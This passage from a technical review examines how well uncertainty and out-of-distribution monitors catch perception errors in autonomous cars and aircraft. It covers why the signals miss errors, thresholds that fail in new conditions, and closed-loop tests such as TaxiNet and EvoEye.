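The three monitors together cut the RER almost in half, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But they also rejected 39% of the correct outputs, and the accepted outputs were still wrong 18% of the time, nearly as often as before. Under the cost rule with a switching limit of 1%, an aircraft would therefore have to use its fallback whether or not a monitor raised an alarm.

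The OOD monitor performed barely better than random rejection on these images. It removed 20% of the errors and 19% of the correct outputs, a difference that could be due to chance because the test had only about 450 errors. Adding it to the other two monitors reduced the RER from 12.7% to 10.5% but did not make the accepted outputs more reliable. The wrong-output monitor was clearly better than the OOD monitor because it removed about as many errors but less than half as many correct outputs.

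The monitors caught mostly different errors. If they were independent, all three together would catch 51% of the errors, based on their individual rates, which is close to the measured 48%. But random rejections are also independent of each other, so independence alone doesn't make a combination useful.

The comparison somewhat overstates the ODD monitor's drawbacks because it counts correct outputs rejected outside the approach cone as losses. Developers did not design the detector to work there, so the aircraft should not use its output even when it happens to be right. Correct outputs that the OOD monitor rejects inside the cone do count as losses, although the team deliberately chose a simple monitor to illustrate the principle.

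The team then corrupted the same images with fog, noise, blur and excessive brightness at three severity levels. The ODD monitor could not detect these changes because it reads only position and attitude. Each pair of numbers in the next table gives the percentage of errors removed, then the percentage of correct outputs lost.

| Corruption | Wrong without monitor | OOD monitor | Wrong-output monitor |
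|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37 / 41 | 21 / 10 |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96 / 94 | 27 / 13 |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16 / 22 | 16 / 18 |
| Extreme brightness | 61% | 100 / 100 | 34 / 25 |
| Light noise | 32% | 100 / nearly 100 | 12 / 17 |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100 / 100 | 6 / 46 |

In six of the fifteen combinations of corruption and severity, the OOD monitor reduced the RER to zero, but only by rejecting all or nearly all of the images. This was sensible for heavy noise, where the detector was wrong on 82% of the images, but less so for light noise, where it was still right on 68%. Under heavy fog, 71% of the detector's outputs were correct, but the monitor accepted only about one in 17 of those correct outputs.

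Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable here because such conditions are rare. That may be reasonable for an aircraft whose pilot can take over or that can abort the landing. But a fog bank usually affects a whole approach, so the aircraft could lose vision-based landing for minutes at a time. A car would have to stop or continue with other sensors whenever visibility dropped.

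The wrong-output monitor kept more correct outputs in fog but was misleading in noise. In heavy noise, it rejected 46% of correct outputs and only 6% of errors. Of the outputs it accepted, 89% were wrong, compared with 82% without a monitor. This supports the team's recommendation to reject clearly corrupted images with an OOD monitor first and use the wrong-output monitor only on the rest. However, this order would not have helped in medium frosted blur, because both monitors rejected a larger share of correct outputs than of errors.

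The detector's error rate is high partly because the IoU limit of 0.7 is strict. A larger detector or a lower limit would produce fewer errors. Dario and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

### Errors removed and correct outputs lost

The table below summarizes the main results. The experiments used different thresholds and definitions of an error, so a higher number in one row doesn't necessarily mean that its signal is better. For segmentation, the available figures are the fall in risk and the share of all pixels rejected, whether or not they were classified correctly.

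| Task | Signal | Errors removed | Correct outputs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Deep ensemble | More than two thirds | Few |
| Small photographs, known classes | Deep ensemble | About 83% | About 15% |
| Small photographs mixed with other photographs | Softmax, ODIN or OpenMax | 95% of unfamiliar images | 46 to 72% of familiar images |
| Street scenes, A2D2 | Mahalanobis distance | Risk falls from 31% to 15% | Half of all pixels rejected |
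| Street scenes, BDD100K | Mahalanobis distance | Risk falls from 43% to 29% | Half of all pixels rejected |
| Runway, clear images | Wrong-output monitor | 20% | 8% |
| Runway, clear images | ODD, OOD and wrong-output monitors | 48% | 39% |
| Runway, heavy fog | OOD monitor | 96% | 94% |
| Runway, heavy noise | Wrong-output monitor | 6% | 46% |

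## Why do the signals miss some perception errors?

In the runway study by Dario and colleagues, three monitors together missed 52% of the errors. Some misses result from how engineers calculate the signal or set its threshold, so a better detector could avoid them. Others occur because the network's features, or even the camera image, lack the information that would reveal the error.

### Confidence far from the training data

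If confidence fell steadily with distance from the training data, a monitor would catch the strangest inputs most easily. As Ulmer and Cinà prove in *Know Your Limits* (2021), several common signals don't behave this way. Their proof applies to classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative values with zero. It has three main steps:

1. As long as the same units are active, the network is a linear function of its input plus a constant, so its logits are $f(x)=Vx+a$. The possible combinations of active units divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$.
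2. If one input feature keeps growing, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. It moves along a straight line, so it can't leave a convex region and return, and the number of regions is finite. From then on, every logit rises or falls at a constant rate.
3. The softmax scores depend only on the differences between the logits. As these differences grow, one score approaches 1, and moving the input further changes almost nothing.

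For example, suppose the logits in the last region are $0.5t$, $0.3t$ and $-0.2t$, where $t$ is the value of the growing feature. The highest softmax score is 72% at $t=5$, 98% at $t=20$ and more than 99.99% at $t=50$, even if the training data contained no values of $t$ above 5.

The proof covers four measures: the highest softmax score, the variance of the class scores across several networks, the entropy of their mean, and mutual information. It therefore applies to deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, but its conclusion for them is weaker. A single network becomes fully confident in one class if its logits change at different rates, whereas an ensemble's uncertainty approaches a fixed value, which may be high if the members favour different classes. In a test with two crescent-shaped classes of points, a single network and an ordinary ensemble both had large regions of constant confidence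 far from the data. An ensemble trained to have more diverse members showed much less of this.

The proof assumes that inputs can move infinitely far from the training data, but camera images can't, because pixel values have a maximum. It also assumes that every logit depends on the growing feature. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether the proof extends to GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU that many newer networks use. The proof explains why a network can be confident about a very strange input, but not how often this happens on the road.

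Ulmer and Cinà point to several designs that might avoid the problem. Engineers can add a model of how common an input is, use evidential networks, treat some of the weights as uncertain, or make the network *distance-aware*. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe distance-aware networks as ones whose features $f(x)$ satisfy

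$$c_1\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\le\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert\le c_2\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

for any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. The lower limit prevents very different images from having nearly the same features, and the upper limit prevents a small change in the image from changing the features drastically. In tests on small images, enforcing these limits more strictly did not make unfamiliar images easier to detect. Postels and colleagues suspect that the usual distance between images, calculated pixel by pixel, means little. Shifting a whole street scene sideways by a few pixels, for instance, can change the pixel values more than removing a distant pedestrian.

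### Features that leave out the difference

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that OOD detectors based on a classifier's features or softmax scores don't determine whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Feature-based detectors determine whether the input's features are unusual, and softmax-based detectors determine whether the classifier is unsure which known label fits.

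A network trained only to distinguish cars from trucks isn't taught how either differs from a dog. If a dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars, the network may confidently label it a truck. Li and colleagues tested a similar case by training a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showing it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from images of the trained classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

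Even if the features contain the difference, the detector can't identify which of them matter. In tests on larger photographs, using only the most informative features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing these features required unfamiliar images, and a choice that improved detection on one collection made it worse on others.

Softmax scores can also be too low for familiar images and too high for unfamiliar ones. Photographs that show several known objects often get a low score, and the scores separated them from unfamiliar photographs with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average.

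Li and colleagues examined six remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Combine features with softmax scores | Better on some collections, no consistent gain |
| Train the network to be uncertain on sample outliers | Most new classes easier to detect, but accuracy under changed conditions fell by more than 10% |
| Ensembles and Bayesian networks | In one test, detection got worse as the familiar training data grew |
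| Add a class for "anything else" | After training with cups and skyscrapers, it recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but often missed hamsters and mice |
| Larger networks and more training data | Slow improvement, with overlap remaining even in the largest network |
| Generative models of the familiar data | A more accurate model was sometimes a worse detector |

The result for Bayesian networks is to be expected, because more training data reduces epistemic uncertainty without making unfamiliar objects disappear from the road.

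Less intuitively, even a perfect generative model of familiar data can be worse at detecting unfamiliar data than a simple rule. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar data follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar data follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the familiar data, −2 is as improbable as 2, although nearly all the unfamiliar values are positive. Flagging values that are improbable under this model gives an AUROC of 86%, whereas flagging high values gives 92%. But a developer would have to know something about the unfamiliar data to know that high values are the suspicious ones.

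The team calls part of the error irreducible because even a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar features couldn't separate them completely. "Irreducible" is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might do better.

A larger reservation about the objection by Li and colleagues is that its force depends on the monitor's purpose. If the monitor is meant to catch wrong labels, doubt between two known classes is useful. It should raise an alarm for a blurred figure that could be a pedestrian or a static object, even if the training data contained thousands like it. The objection therefore applies most strongly to objects of new classes, for which every available label is wrong.

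### Why a perfect OOD detector would still miss errors

Even a perfect OOD detector does not detect errors perfectly, as the earlier example with foggy images showed. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make this a central argument against judging monitors by OOD detection in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. The table extends the example to objects of new classes, using 1,000 invented images.

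| Images | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | Perfect OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar streets | 860 | 40 | Accepts all 900 |
| Known classes in unfamiliar snow | 50 | 30 | Rejects all 80 |
| Objects of new classes | 0 | 20 | Rejects all 20 |

The detector catches 50 of the 90 errors and rejects 50 correct outputs. The RER falls from 9% to 4% and the RAR from 91% to 86%. The remaining 4% are all errors on familiar streets, so better OOD detection can't reduce them.

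Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector in 54 experiments with small photographs and images of house numbers, using the known origin of each image. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most experiments. When the team had blurred, brightened or pixelated the images or altered them with adversarial attacks, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct outputs.

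The share of errors that an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector misses depends heavily on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If a network misreads 8% of familiar images and half of all images show new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 93% of the errors. If only one image in 100 shows a new class, which might be more realistic on a road, it catches 11%.

There is also no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in three steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. An experimenter could reasonably start calling the images OOD at any of these steps, whereas each label the network predicts is either right or wrong.

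The best argument for OOD detection is that it needs no examples of errors and that networks tend to make more errors on unfamiliar inputs. How well it predicts errors depends on the images. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) used three OOD detectors to predict whether an object detector had missed a person. On everyday photographs like the training data, their AUROC was between 52% and 54%. On unfamiliar images, such as drawings, paintings and bad-weather scenes, two reached 66% and 69%, while the third stayed at 52%.

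### Objects that the network never detects

A monitor can check the box, class and score of a false detection. When the detector misses a pedestrian, it may still have produced a candidate box with a score just below its reporting limit. Lowering the limit would then recover the pedestrian but also produce more false detections. If the detector produced no candidate at all, the monitor has no score to check, and the list of detections is the same as for an empty road.

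The scores of the other objects in the scene don't help much either. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tried to identify lidar frames in which a detector had missed at least one road user within a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. About 15% of the test frames contained such a miss. A monitor that gave a warning when the highest score in the frame was low had an AUROC of 43.6%, worse than guessing. *TRIM* attributes this to frames with misses tending to contain more objects, so at least one of them is likely to get a high score.

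Yatbaz and colleagues' own monitor uses summary statistics of the detector's internal features over four frames. It reached an AUROC of 70.4%, compared with 68.6% for a version that used one frame. To catch 80% of the frames where the detector missed an object, it had to raise false alarms on 50% of the other frames, so only about 22% of its alarms would be correct. Catching 95% would raise the false alarm rate to 76%. The monitor also doesn't show where the missed object is. They recommend using it to supplement other evidence.

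Misses are hard to measure. *LFA* (2026) notes that a detector's average precision, a common training target for monitors, can hide a single missed object, and it trains its monitor directly on misses. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) checked the labels of widely used image collections and found that human annotators also overlook objects. If the annotator and the network both overlook a cyclist, the test doesn't count the miss.

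A segmentation network gives every pixel a confidence score, including the pixels of a pedestrian it overlooks, but this helps only if those pixels score low. In simulated street scenes with the sun just below the horizon, Postels and colleagues found that all the networks they tested tended to label the whole sky as "building". The softmax scores showed uncertainty only near the borders of objects and were confident across large mislabeled areas, where Monte Carlo dropout and the two newer methods they tested gave higher uncertainty.

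Zimmermann and colleagues compare the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained on images without labels. Their monitor converts each set of features into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. It is trained on labelled examples to make the angle small when the detector has found every person and large when it has missed someone. Two unrelated lists of this length are usually almost at right angles, so the monitor should also raise an alarm if either network produces meaningless features for an input.

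Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the test photographs. It found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted, with the threshold set to reject 5% of the photographs in which the detector had missed nobody. When the three OOD detectors chose which photographs to accept, the figure was at most 65.5%. This comparison is uneven because the OOD detectors had not learned from labelled misses, but a monitor trained on labelled misses with DINO's features alone reached only 69.1%. Combining both networks' features without the angle gave 83.7%, so most of the gain seems to come from the second network and the labels together. The monitor only rejects the photograph and doesn't find the missed person, and the car has to run a second large network.

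A real car doesn't vanish for a fraction of a second. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) describes a check that flags objects that appear or disappear for less than a set time. A tracker can bridge such gaps by keeping an object in its list for several frames. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, a car approaches a stopped vehicle, the tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more missed detections lead to a crash.

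If each frame had an independent 10% chance of a miss, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be $10^{-14}$. If the first miss still had a 10% chance but each miss made the next one 90% likely, the probability would be 2.5%. Misses do persist in practice. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) shows a detector missing a vehicle ahead in three consecutive time steps, and proposes a tracker that accounts for such repeated misses.

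Tracking also requires at least one detection to start from. In videos of animals, *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019) found that the detector rarely spotted an animal once and then missed it in several later frames. Tracking therefore recovered very few more animals, and the false detections it added outweighed the gain.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) looks for missed objects where they would change the planner's action. It finds these places by adding hypothetical objects to the scene, then runs a second detector on those parts of the image. In one example, the first detector missed a car parked partly in the lane with a person at its open boot, and the planner kept its speed. The second detector found the car, and the planner slowed down. This method doesn't need a score for the missed object, but the second detector has to recognise the object in the same camera image.

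**A second sensor.** Unlike a second network, a lidar can also reveal objects that the camera did not record clearly.

### Thresholds and rankings that fail in new conditions

Suppose a network is wrong on 1% of images in daylight and its monitor catches 80% of the errors, so the RER is 0.2%. At night the network is wrong on 5%, and many of those errors get scores typical of correct outputs in daylight. If the monitor catches only 40% of the errors at night, the RER is 3%, which is 15 times as high. The network's higher error rate accounts for a factor of five, and the outdated threshold for a factor of three.

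Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied how well thresholds work when engineers don't know which problem to expect. They tested 24 monitors for image classifiers on nine problems each, including new classes, blur and adversarial attacks. The thresholds worked best when they chose them using both familiar images and examples of the problem the monitor would face.

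Adding examples of the other eight problems when setting the threshold did not reliably help, because the problems affected the scores in such different ways. The resulting threshold could be far too strict or far too lenient for the problem that occurred. For an unknown problem, the team recommends using only familiar images and maximising the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs accepted. In 116 of 864 experiments, maximising the ordinary F1 score led to a threshold that rejected every test image.

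Engineers can often anticipate some conditions, such as fog or low sun, and collect examples of them. The result is most worrying for conditions that nobody anticipated. These can also arise in the vehicle itself. Hodge and colleagues describe a camera that starts to produce blurred images, a worn mounting that lets the camera vibrate more, and a software module that mixes up Celsius and Fahrenheit.

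The experiments by Dang and colleagues used small photographs, but Zimmermann and colleagues found a similar loss under more realistic conditions. They chose their monitor's threshold on everyday photographs and applied it unchanged to images with rain, snow or fog. The share of people detected rose only from 66.1% across all images to 71.4% in the images the monitor accepted. This reduced the share of missed people by 16%, compared with 57% on everyday photographs. Across all six unfamiliar kinds of images, the detector found 34.2% of the people in accepted images, compared with 29.1% when every image was accepted. The paper's conclusion nevertheless gives a figure of 85% for new visual domains.

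A new threshold can't repair a signal that no longer ranks outputs correctly. Postels and colleagues trained segmentation networks on simulated midday scenes from CARLA, then lowered the sun step by step until it was below the horizon. They sorted the images by average uncertainty and measured how well this order matched the network's accuracy. A random order scores 0 and a perfect order scores 100.

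| Signal | Score as daylight changes |
|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 25.9 |
| SNGP (distance-aware network) | 66.7 |
| MIR (features that must allow the image to be rebuilt) | 72.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.2 |

All four methods had similar accuracy at midday, so testing only under training conditions would not have shown how differently they would rank their networks' errors at dusk. SNGP and MIR clearly improved on softmax and need only one pass through the network. Dropout did much better than either but needs several passes. The scores describe whole images, so they don't show whether dropout would identify the pixels of one missed pedestrian.

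### What better detectors could fix

Monitors can improve considerably by learning from the network's actual errors, and even a small change in this direction helps. Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including those that the network misclassifies, so the monitor treats those errors as normal. When Guérin and colleagues removed the misclassified images, the share of errors that one monitor caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%. Better-chosen thresholds and distance-aware features could catch more errors without a new sensor.

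If the network has discarded the relevant information, the monitor needs another source, which can be a second network that processes the same image. The second network is more likely to retain that information if it is trained for a different task. If both networks were trained only to separate cars from trucks, they might make the same mistake on an image of a dog.

A monitor that reads only the camera image cannot recover information the camera did not record. For example, a pedestrian in dark clothing on an unlit road may leave almost no trace in the pixels, so the monitor lacks the same information as the perception network it checks. A lidar emits its own light and may detect her. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem at the level of the whole vehicle, with a collision avoidance design that engineers can verify despite faults in obstacle detection.

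A change in conditions can be easier to detect without the camera. A rain sensor, or the vehicle's position and the time of day, can show that a threshold chosen for dry daylight no longer applies, even when the image features look normal. But other sensors and data sources also make errors. A lidar may register spray or exhaust as an obstacle, so a car that gives lidar priority over the camera will sometimes brake unnecessarily.

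## Do the signals prevent collisions when the vehicle is driving?

Testing whether a signal prevents collisions requires letting the vehicle drive. In such a closed-loop test, each decision changes what the vehicle perceives next, and experimenters count collisions, departures from the road or completed routes. Some studies only check whether a signal predicts a failure, without letting the vehicle respond to it. When the vehicle does respond, it can prevent far fewer failures than the detection rate suggests.

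### Why fewer wrong frames may not mean fewer collisions

The error rate per frame doesn't measure how long errors last, so it can fall while collisions become more common. Suppose a car at 50 km/h has a clear view of a pedestrian 60 metres ahead and needs 30 metres to stop. At ten frames per second, the network has about 22 frames to detect her in time. If it misses pedestrians in 30% of frames at random, it will almost certainly do so. Now suppose developers retrain the network, and it misses pedestrians in only 3% of frames, but those frames all come from the 3% of encounters where it never detects the pedestrian. The new network makes a tenth as many errors, but the car fails to brake in 3 of every 100 encounters.

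A warning must also come early enough. If a car heads for a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, reacts after a delay $\rho$ and brakes at $b$, it can stop in time only if the warning comes at least

$$t=\rho+\frac{v}{2b}$$

before the collision would happen. With braking at 6 m/s² and no delay, this is 1.2 seconds at 50 km/h and 2.3 seconds at 100 km/h. On snow, where the car might manage only 2 m/s², it is 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h. A later warning can still reduce the harm. A car that brakes on a dry road one second before impact slows from 50 to 18 km/h.

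Driving more cautiously then changes the images the vehicle receives. If the car slows to 30 km/h, the network gets 36 frames over the same 30 metres instead of 22, so it has more chances to correct a random error. But if the car stops because an image is unfamiliar, it keeps receiving that image, and the alarm may never end. A car that waits at a junction also meets different traffic from one that drives on. Recorded images can't show these effects because the recording stays the same regardless of the monitor's output.

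### Predicting failures before they happen

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested whether uncertainty rises before a simulated car leaves the road. The car used DAVE-2, an Nvidia network that computes the steering angle directly from the camera image. DAVE-2 has no separate perception output to check, so they measured uncertainty as the spread of steering angles from a deep ensemble or from Monte Carlo dropout. The monitor raises an alarm when the highest uncertainty within a time window exceeds a threshold, set so that driving in sunshine, the training condition, should rarely trigger an alarm.

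The recordings contained 265 failures. Some happened in rain, snow, fog or darkness, which were absent from the training data. Others happened in sunshine with "mutants", versions of the network with deliberate faults. The table shows the share of failures that each monitor predicted, averaged over extreme conditions, milder weather and mutants. The last column shows the share of alarms that were correct at three seconds. SelfOracle and ThirdEye are earlier monitors: SelfOracle uses the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, and ThirdEye uses maps of the image areas that most influence the network.

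| Monitor | 1 second ahead | 2 seconds ahead | 3 seconds ahead | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 89% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 71% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 95% | 83% | 34% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 53% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |

Earlier work in the same simulator found that three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at the car's speed of 30 mph (48 km/h). At that lead time, the ensembles still predicted five of every six failures. An ensemble of five networks predicted as many failures as one of 50 but raised more false alarms. The smaller ensemble took 2.5 milliseconds per image on a desktop processor and the larger took 17.7, so both could keep up with a camera.

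However, Grewal and colleagues count false alarms only on laps in sunshine, which favours the monitors. An alarm that sounded throughout a snowy lap would predict every failure on that lap and never count as false. This may explain why the ensembles predicted all failures three seconds ahead in the most extreme conditions but only 70% to 79% in milder weather.

The mutants are a harder test because they drove in familiar, sunny conditions. The ensemble of 50 networks predicted 81% of their failures three seconds ahead, compared with 41% for SelfOracle, which reacts only to unusual images. But the team had to retrain DAVE-2 to build the ensembles, and then ran them on existing recordings. The networks whose disagreement predicted a failure were therefore not the ones that had driven the car off the road.

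*EvoEye* presents a monitor for whole driving systems and tests it on Baidu's open-source Apollo in the CARLA simulator. Apollo processed the simulated sensor data itself, so its perception errors were part of the test. The monitor uses the last ten frames of Apollo's internal data to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds. It doesn't use an uncertainty estimate from the perception network.

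One test scenario had vehicles cutting in on a motorway, where 25 of 100 test drives ended in a collision. The other had vehicles turning and crossing at an intersection, where 92 of 177 did. In the table, a frame counts as dangerous if a collision followed within three seconds. The false-alarm rate is the target share of safe frames that trigger a warning.

| Result | False-alarm rate | Motorway | Intersection |
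|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous frames detected | 5% | 47% | 76% |
| Dangerous frames detected | 1% | 18% | 54% |
| Collisions predicted by three warnings in a row | 1% | 33% | 83% |
| Mean lead time of these predictions | 5% | 2.3 s | 2.5 s |
| Mean lead time of these predictions | 1% | 2.0 s | 2.1 s |

Simpler rules did worse. At the 5% rate, a rule based on time to collision, calculated from the positions and speeds that Apollo perceived, identified 23% of the dangerous frames on the motorway and 22% at the intersection. The safe distances of RSS, the formal driving rules that PURSS builds on, identified 32% and 27%.

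Even so, a 5% false-alarm rate would be hard to tolerate. The motorway drives averaged about 550 frames, so a safe drive of that length would contain around 28 false warnings, or around 6 at the 1% rate. The car could wait for several warnings in a row before braking, but the monitor would then predict fewer collisions. At the 5% rate, it predicted 81% of the motorway collisions when one warning was enough and 35% when ten in a row were required. SelfOracle did better with one warning (97%) and worse with ten (12%), so the choice of monitor depends on how many warnings in a row the car will wait for.

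The lead times are also tight. By the formula above, 2.3 seconds is just enough for a car travelling at 100 km/h to stop for a stationary obstacle if it brakes immediately. A vehicle that cuts in is moving, so the car may not have to stop completely. But the averages leave out the collisions that the monitor missed. *EvoEye* also states that a three-second horizon does not guarantee enough time to intervene.

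The developers searched the simulator for scenarios in which the monitor was wrong and retrained it on them. This raised the share of dangerous frames it detected at the 5% rate from 47% to 54% on the motorway and from 76% to 78% at the intersection. In another experiment, a version that read only Apollo's list of detected obstacles did almost as well as the full monitor, with F1 scores of 25.7 against 28.4 on the motorway and 63.2 against 64.8 at the intersection. Much of the monitor's warning signal thus seems to come from dangerous traffic rather than from signs that perception is unreliable.

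The car did not act on warnings in either study, so the results show how often it would have been warned of a failure, but not how many failures it would have avoided.

### Looking again or slowing down on the taxiway

Experiments with TaxiNet test how an alarm affects the vehicle. TaxiNet is a network in an experimental Boeing system for steering aircraft along taxiways. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A simple controller then steers the aircraft back towards the line.

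In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated the risk that an aircraft leaves the taxiway, without simulating any images. They divided the aircraft's position into five zones and its heading into three, then used 11,108 images to measure how often TaxiNet reports each zone for each true zone. These probabilities replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain, where the controller responds to the reported zones and the aircraft moves accordingly.

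The monitor rejects a reading when values inside the network match patterns that accompanied large errors on other images. The aircraft then takes a new picture, and after ten rejections in a row it enters a safe state. The monitor rejected 17.9% of the images. For heading, it rejected 34% of the wrong readings and 11% of the right ones, which raised accuracy from 70% to 76%.

This modest gain has a larger effect on the risk of leaving the taxiway. An aircraft that starts on the centre line, heading straight, can leave the taxiway within three control steps only if it makes three wrong decisions in a row. In nearly all such cases, it turns right unnecessarily and then fails twice to steer back. The published model gives the following probabilities.

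| | Turns right | Fails to steer back | Fails again | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without monitor | 27% | 20% | 17% | 0.9% |
| With monitor | 24% | 15% | 11% | 0.4% |

The monitor reduces the three probabilities by 11%, 25% and 35%, and their product by more than half. The risk of turning more than 35 degrees away from the centre line within three steps also falls by about half, from 1.7% to 0.8%.

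This calculation assumes that each picture is independent of the others. If a shadow that causes one wrong reading also makes the next one likely, the risk is higher and the monitor may help less. The assumption also makes rejections look harmless. If each picture has an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, ten rejections in a row happen about three times in 100 million, but glare could easily spoil all ten pictures. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that conditions match their test data, so the result doesn't cover a change in the weather.

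Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, used a flight simulator to find out which perception errors matter. For a dense grid of positions and headings, they calculated whether TaxiNet would steer the aircraft off the runway within eight seconds. The size of an error was a poor guide to whether this would happen, because the controller could recover from large errors in some places but not from small ones in others. Disagreement among five separately trained networks was also a poor guide, since the networks disagreed in some places where the aircraft was safe and agreed on a wrong reading in some where it was in danger.

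The team therefore trained a monitor on outcomes, labelling 240,000 images by whether an aircraft starting from that point would leave the runway. They then tested it at a time of day missing from the training data, including at two new airports, where it detected 90% to 97% of the dangerous images. It had learned, for instance, to flag some runway markings that TaxiNet mistakes for the centre line. It did poorly on yellow lines, which its training runways lacked.

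After each alarm, the aircraft reduces its speed by 0.01 m/s, so it comes to a stop if the alarms continue. On one runway, this reduced the share of starting states that lead off the runway from 25.75% to 18.24%. Slowing down therefore prevented only 29% of the failures, although the monitor detected about 92% of the dangerous images on that runway.

Part of this gap probably comes from the response and not the monitor. Some starting states are so close to the edge that no response would help. The braking is also so gentle that, at 25 images per second (the rate the system reached with the monitor running), an aircraft moving at 5 m/s would need 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. Always keeping a planned stop reachable, as Sinha and colleagues do, would probably prevent more failures.

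The 29% could also be too high. If Gupta and colleagues kept the eight-second horizon for this comparison, they counted an aircraft as safe even if it was heading for the edge but moving too slowly to reach it in that time.

A stricter alarm threshold catches more failures but slows more aircraft that are in no danger. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) uses conformal prediction to choose a threshold that should catch 99.5% of dangerous images. In the new test conditions, which the guarantee does not cover, this threshold caught 99.2% on average but only 98.1% at Newark airport in clear weather. At San Francisco in clear weather, the stricter threshold reduced the monitor's accuracy from 85% to 72%, and nearly all of its mistakes were false alarms.

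### A driver that knows its own perception faults

When a monitor is imperfect, it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from its signal or from how the vehicle uses it. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by giving a driving agent perfect knowledge of its perception faults.

The agent learned by trial and error in CARLA to drive 150 metres along a straight road behind two cars that braked periodically. It controlled only the accelerator and the brake, and it saw the road as a coarse segmentation map from above. It earned points for speed and a bonus for finishing, and lost points if it collided or ran out of time. Four types of fault deleted other vehicles from the map, and the informed agent received a code for the current one. In the mixed test, the agent's perception switched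 at random between these faults and correct perception every 50 to 400 time steps.

The table compares three agents, each with 60 drives per test. The last two columns describe their behaviour in the mixed test.

| Training | Finished, correct perception | Finished, mixed faults | Share of braking | Average gap to car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct perception | 85% | 0% | 22% | 23 m |
| Faults, not informed | 70% | 58% | 70% | 38 m |
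| Faults, informed | 60% | 33% | 57% | 29 m |

The agent trained on correct perception always hit the car ahead when the map did not show it. The agent trained with faults but not told about them drove defensively, keeping long gaps and braking often. The informed agent braked less and adapted to the situation. In one drive, it closed the gap when the code indicated correct perception and fell back when the code indicated that a car ahead was missing from the map. But it finished only 33% of the mixed-fault drives, 25 percentage points fewer than the uninformed agent, according to the appendix.

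Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the informed agent generally accomplishes its task faster while accounting for risks. Its drives in the mixed test were shorter, averaging 2,516 time steps compared with 3,818. But a collision also ends a drive, so the shorter time may partly reflect the agent's lower completion rate. Not every unfinished drive ended in a collision, because the agent may have run out of time.

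The comparison supports the claim that an agent can learn to change its driving in response to information about its perception. It gives no evidence that the information made driving safer, and the informed agent had the lower completion rate. It also does not show that such information is harmful in general, because an agent could learn to ignore it, as DeepDECS can with a useless monitor. The informed agent also earned about 16% less reward in the mixed test, which suggests that training had not found the best use of the information. The 25-point difference in completion rates over the 60 drives is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study seems to compare only one trained agent of each kind, and retraining might reverse the result.

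The code that gave the agent "perfect" knowledge indicated that the car ahead was missing from the map, but not where it was. The agent chose each action from the current observation alone, so it couldn't remember where it had last seen the car. When a car ahead was missing for the whole drive, neither of the two agents trained with faults finished more than 10% of the time. A tracker that kept the car's last position and speed might have made the code much more useful.

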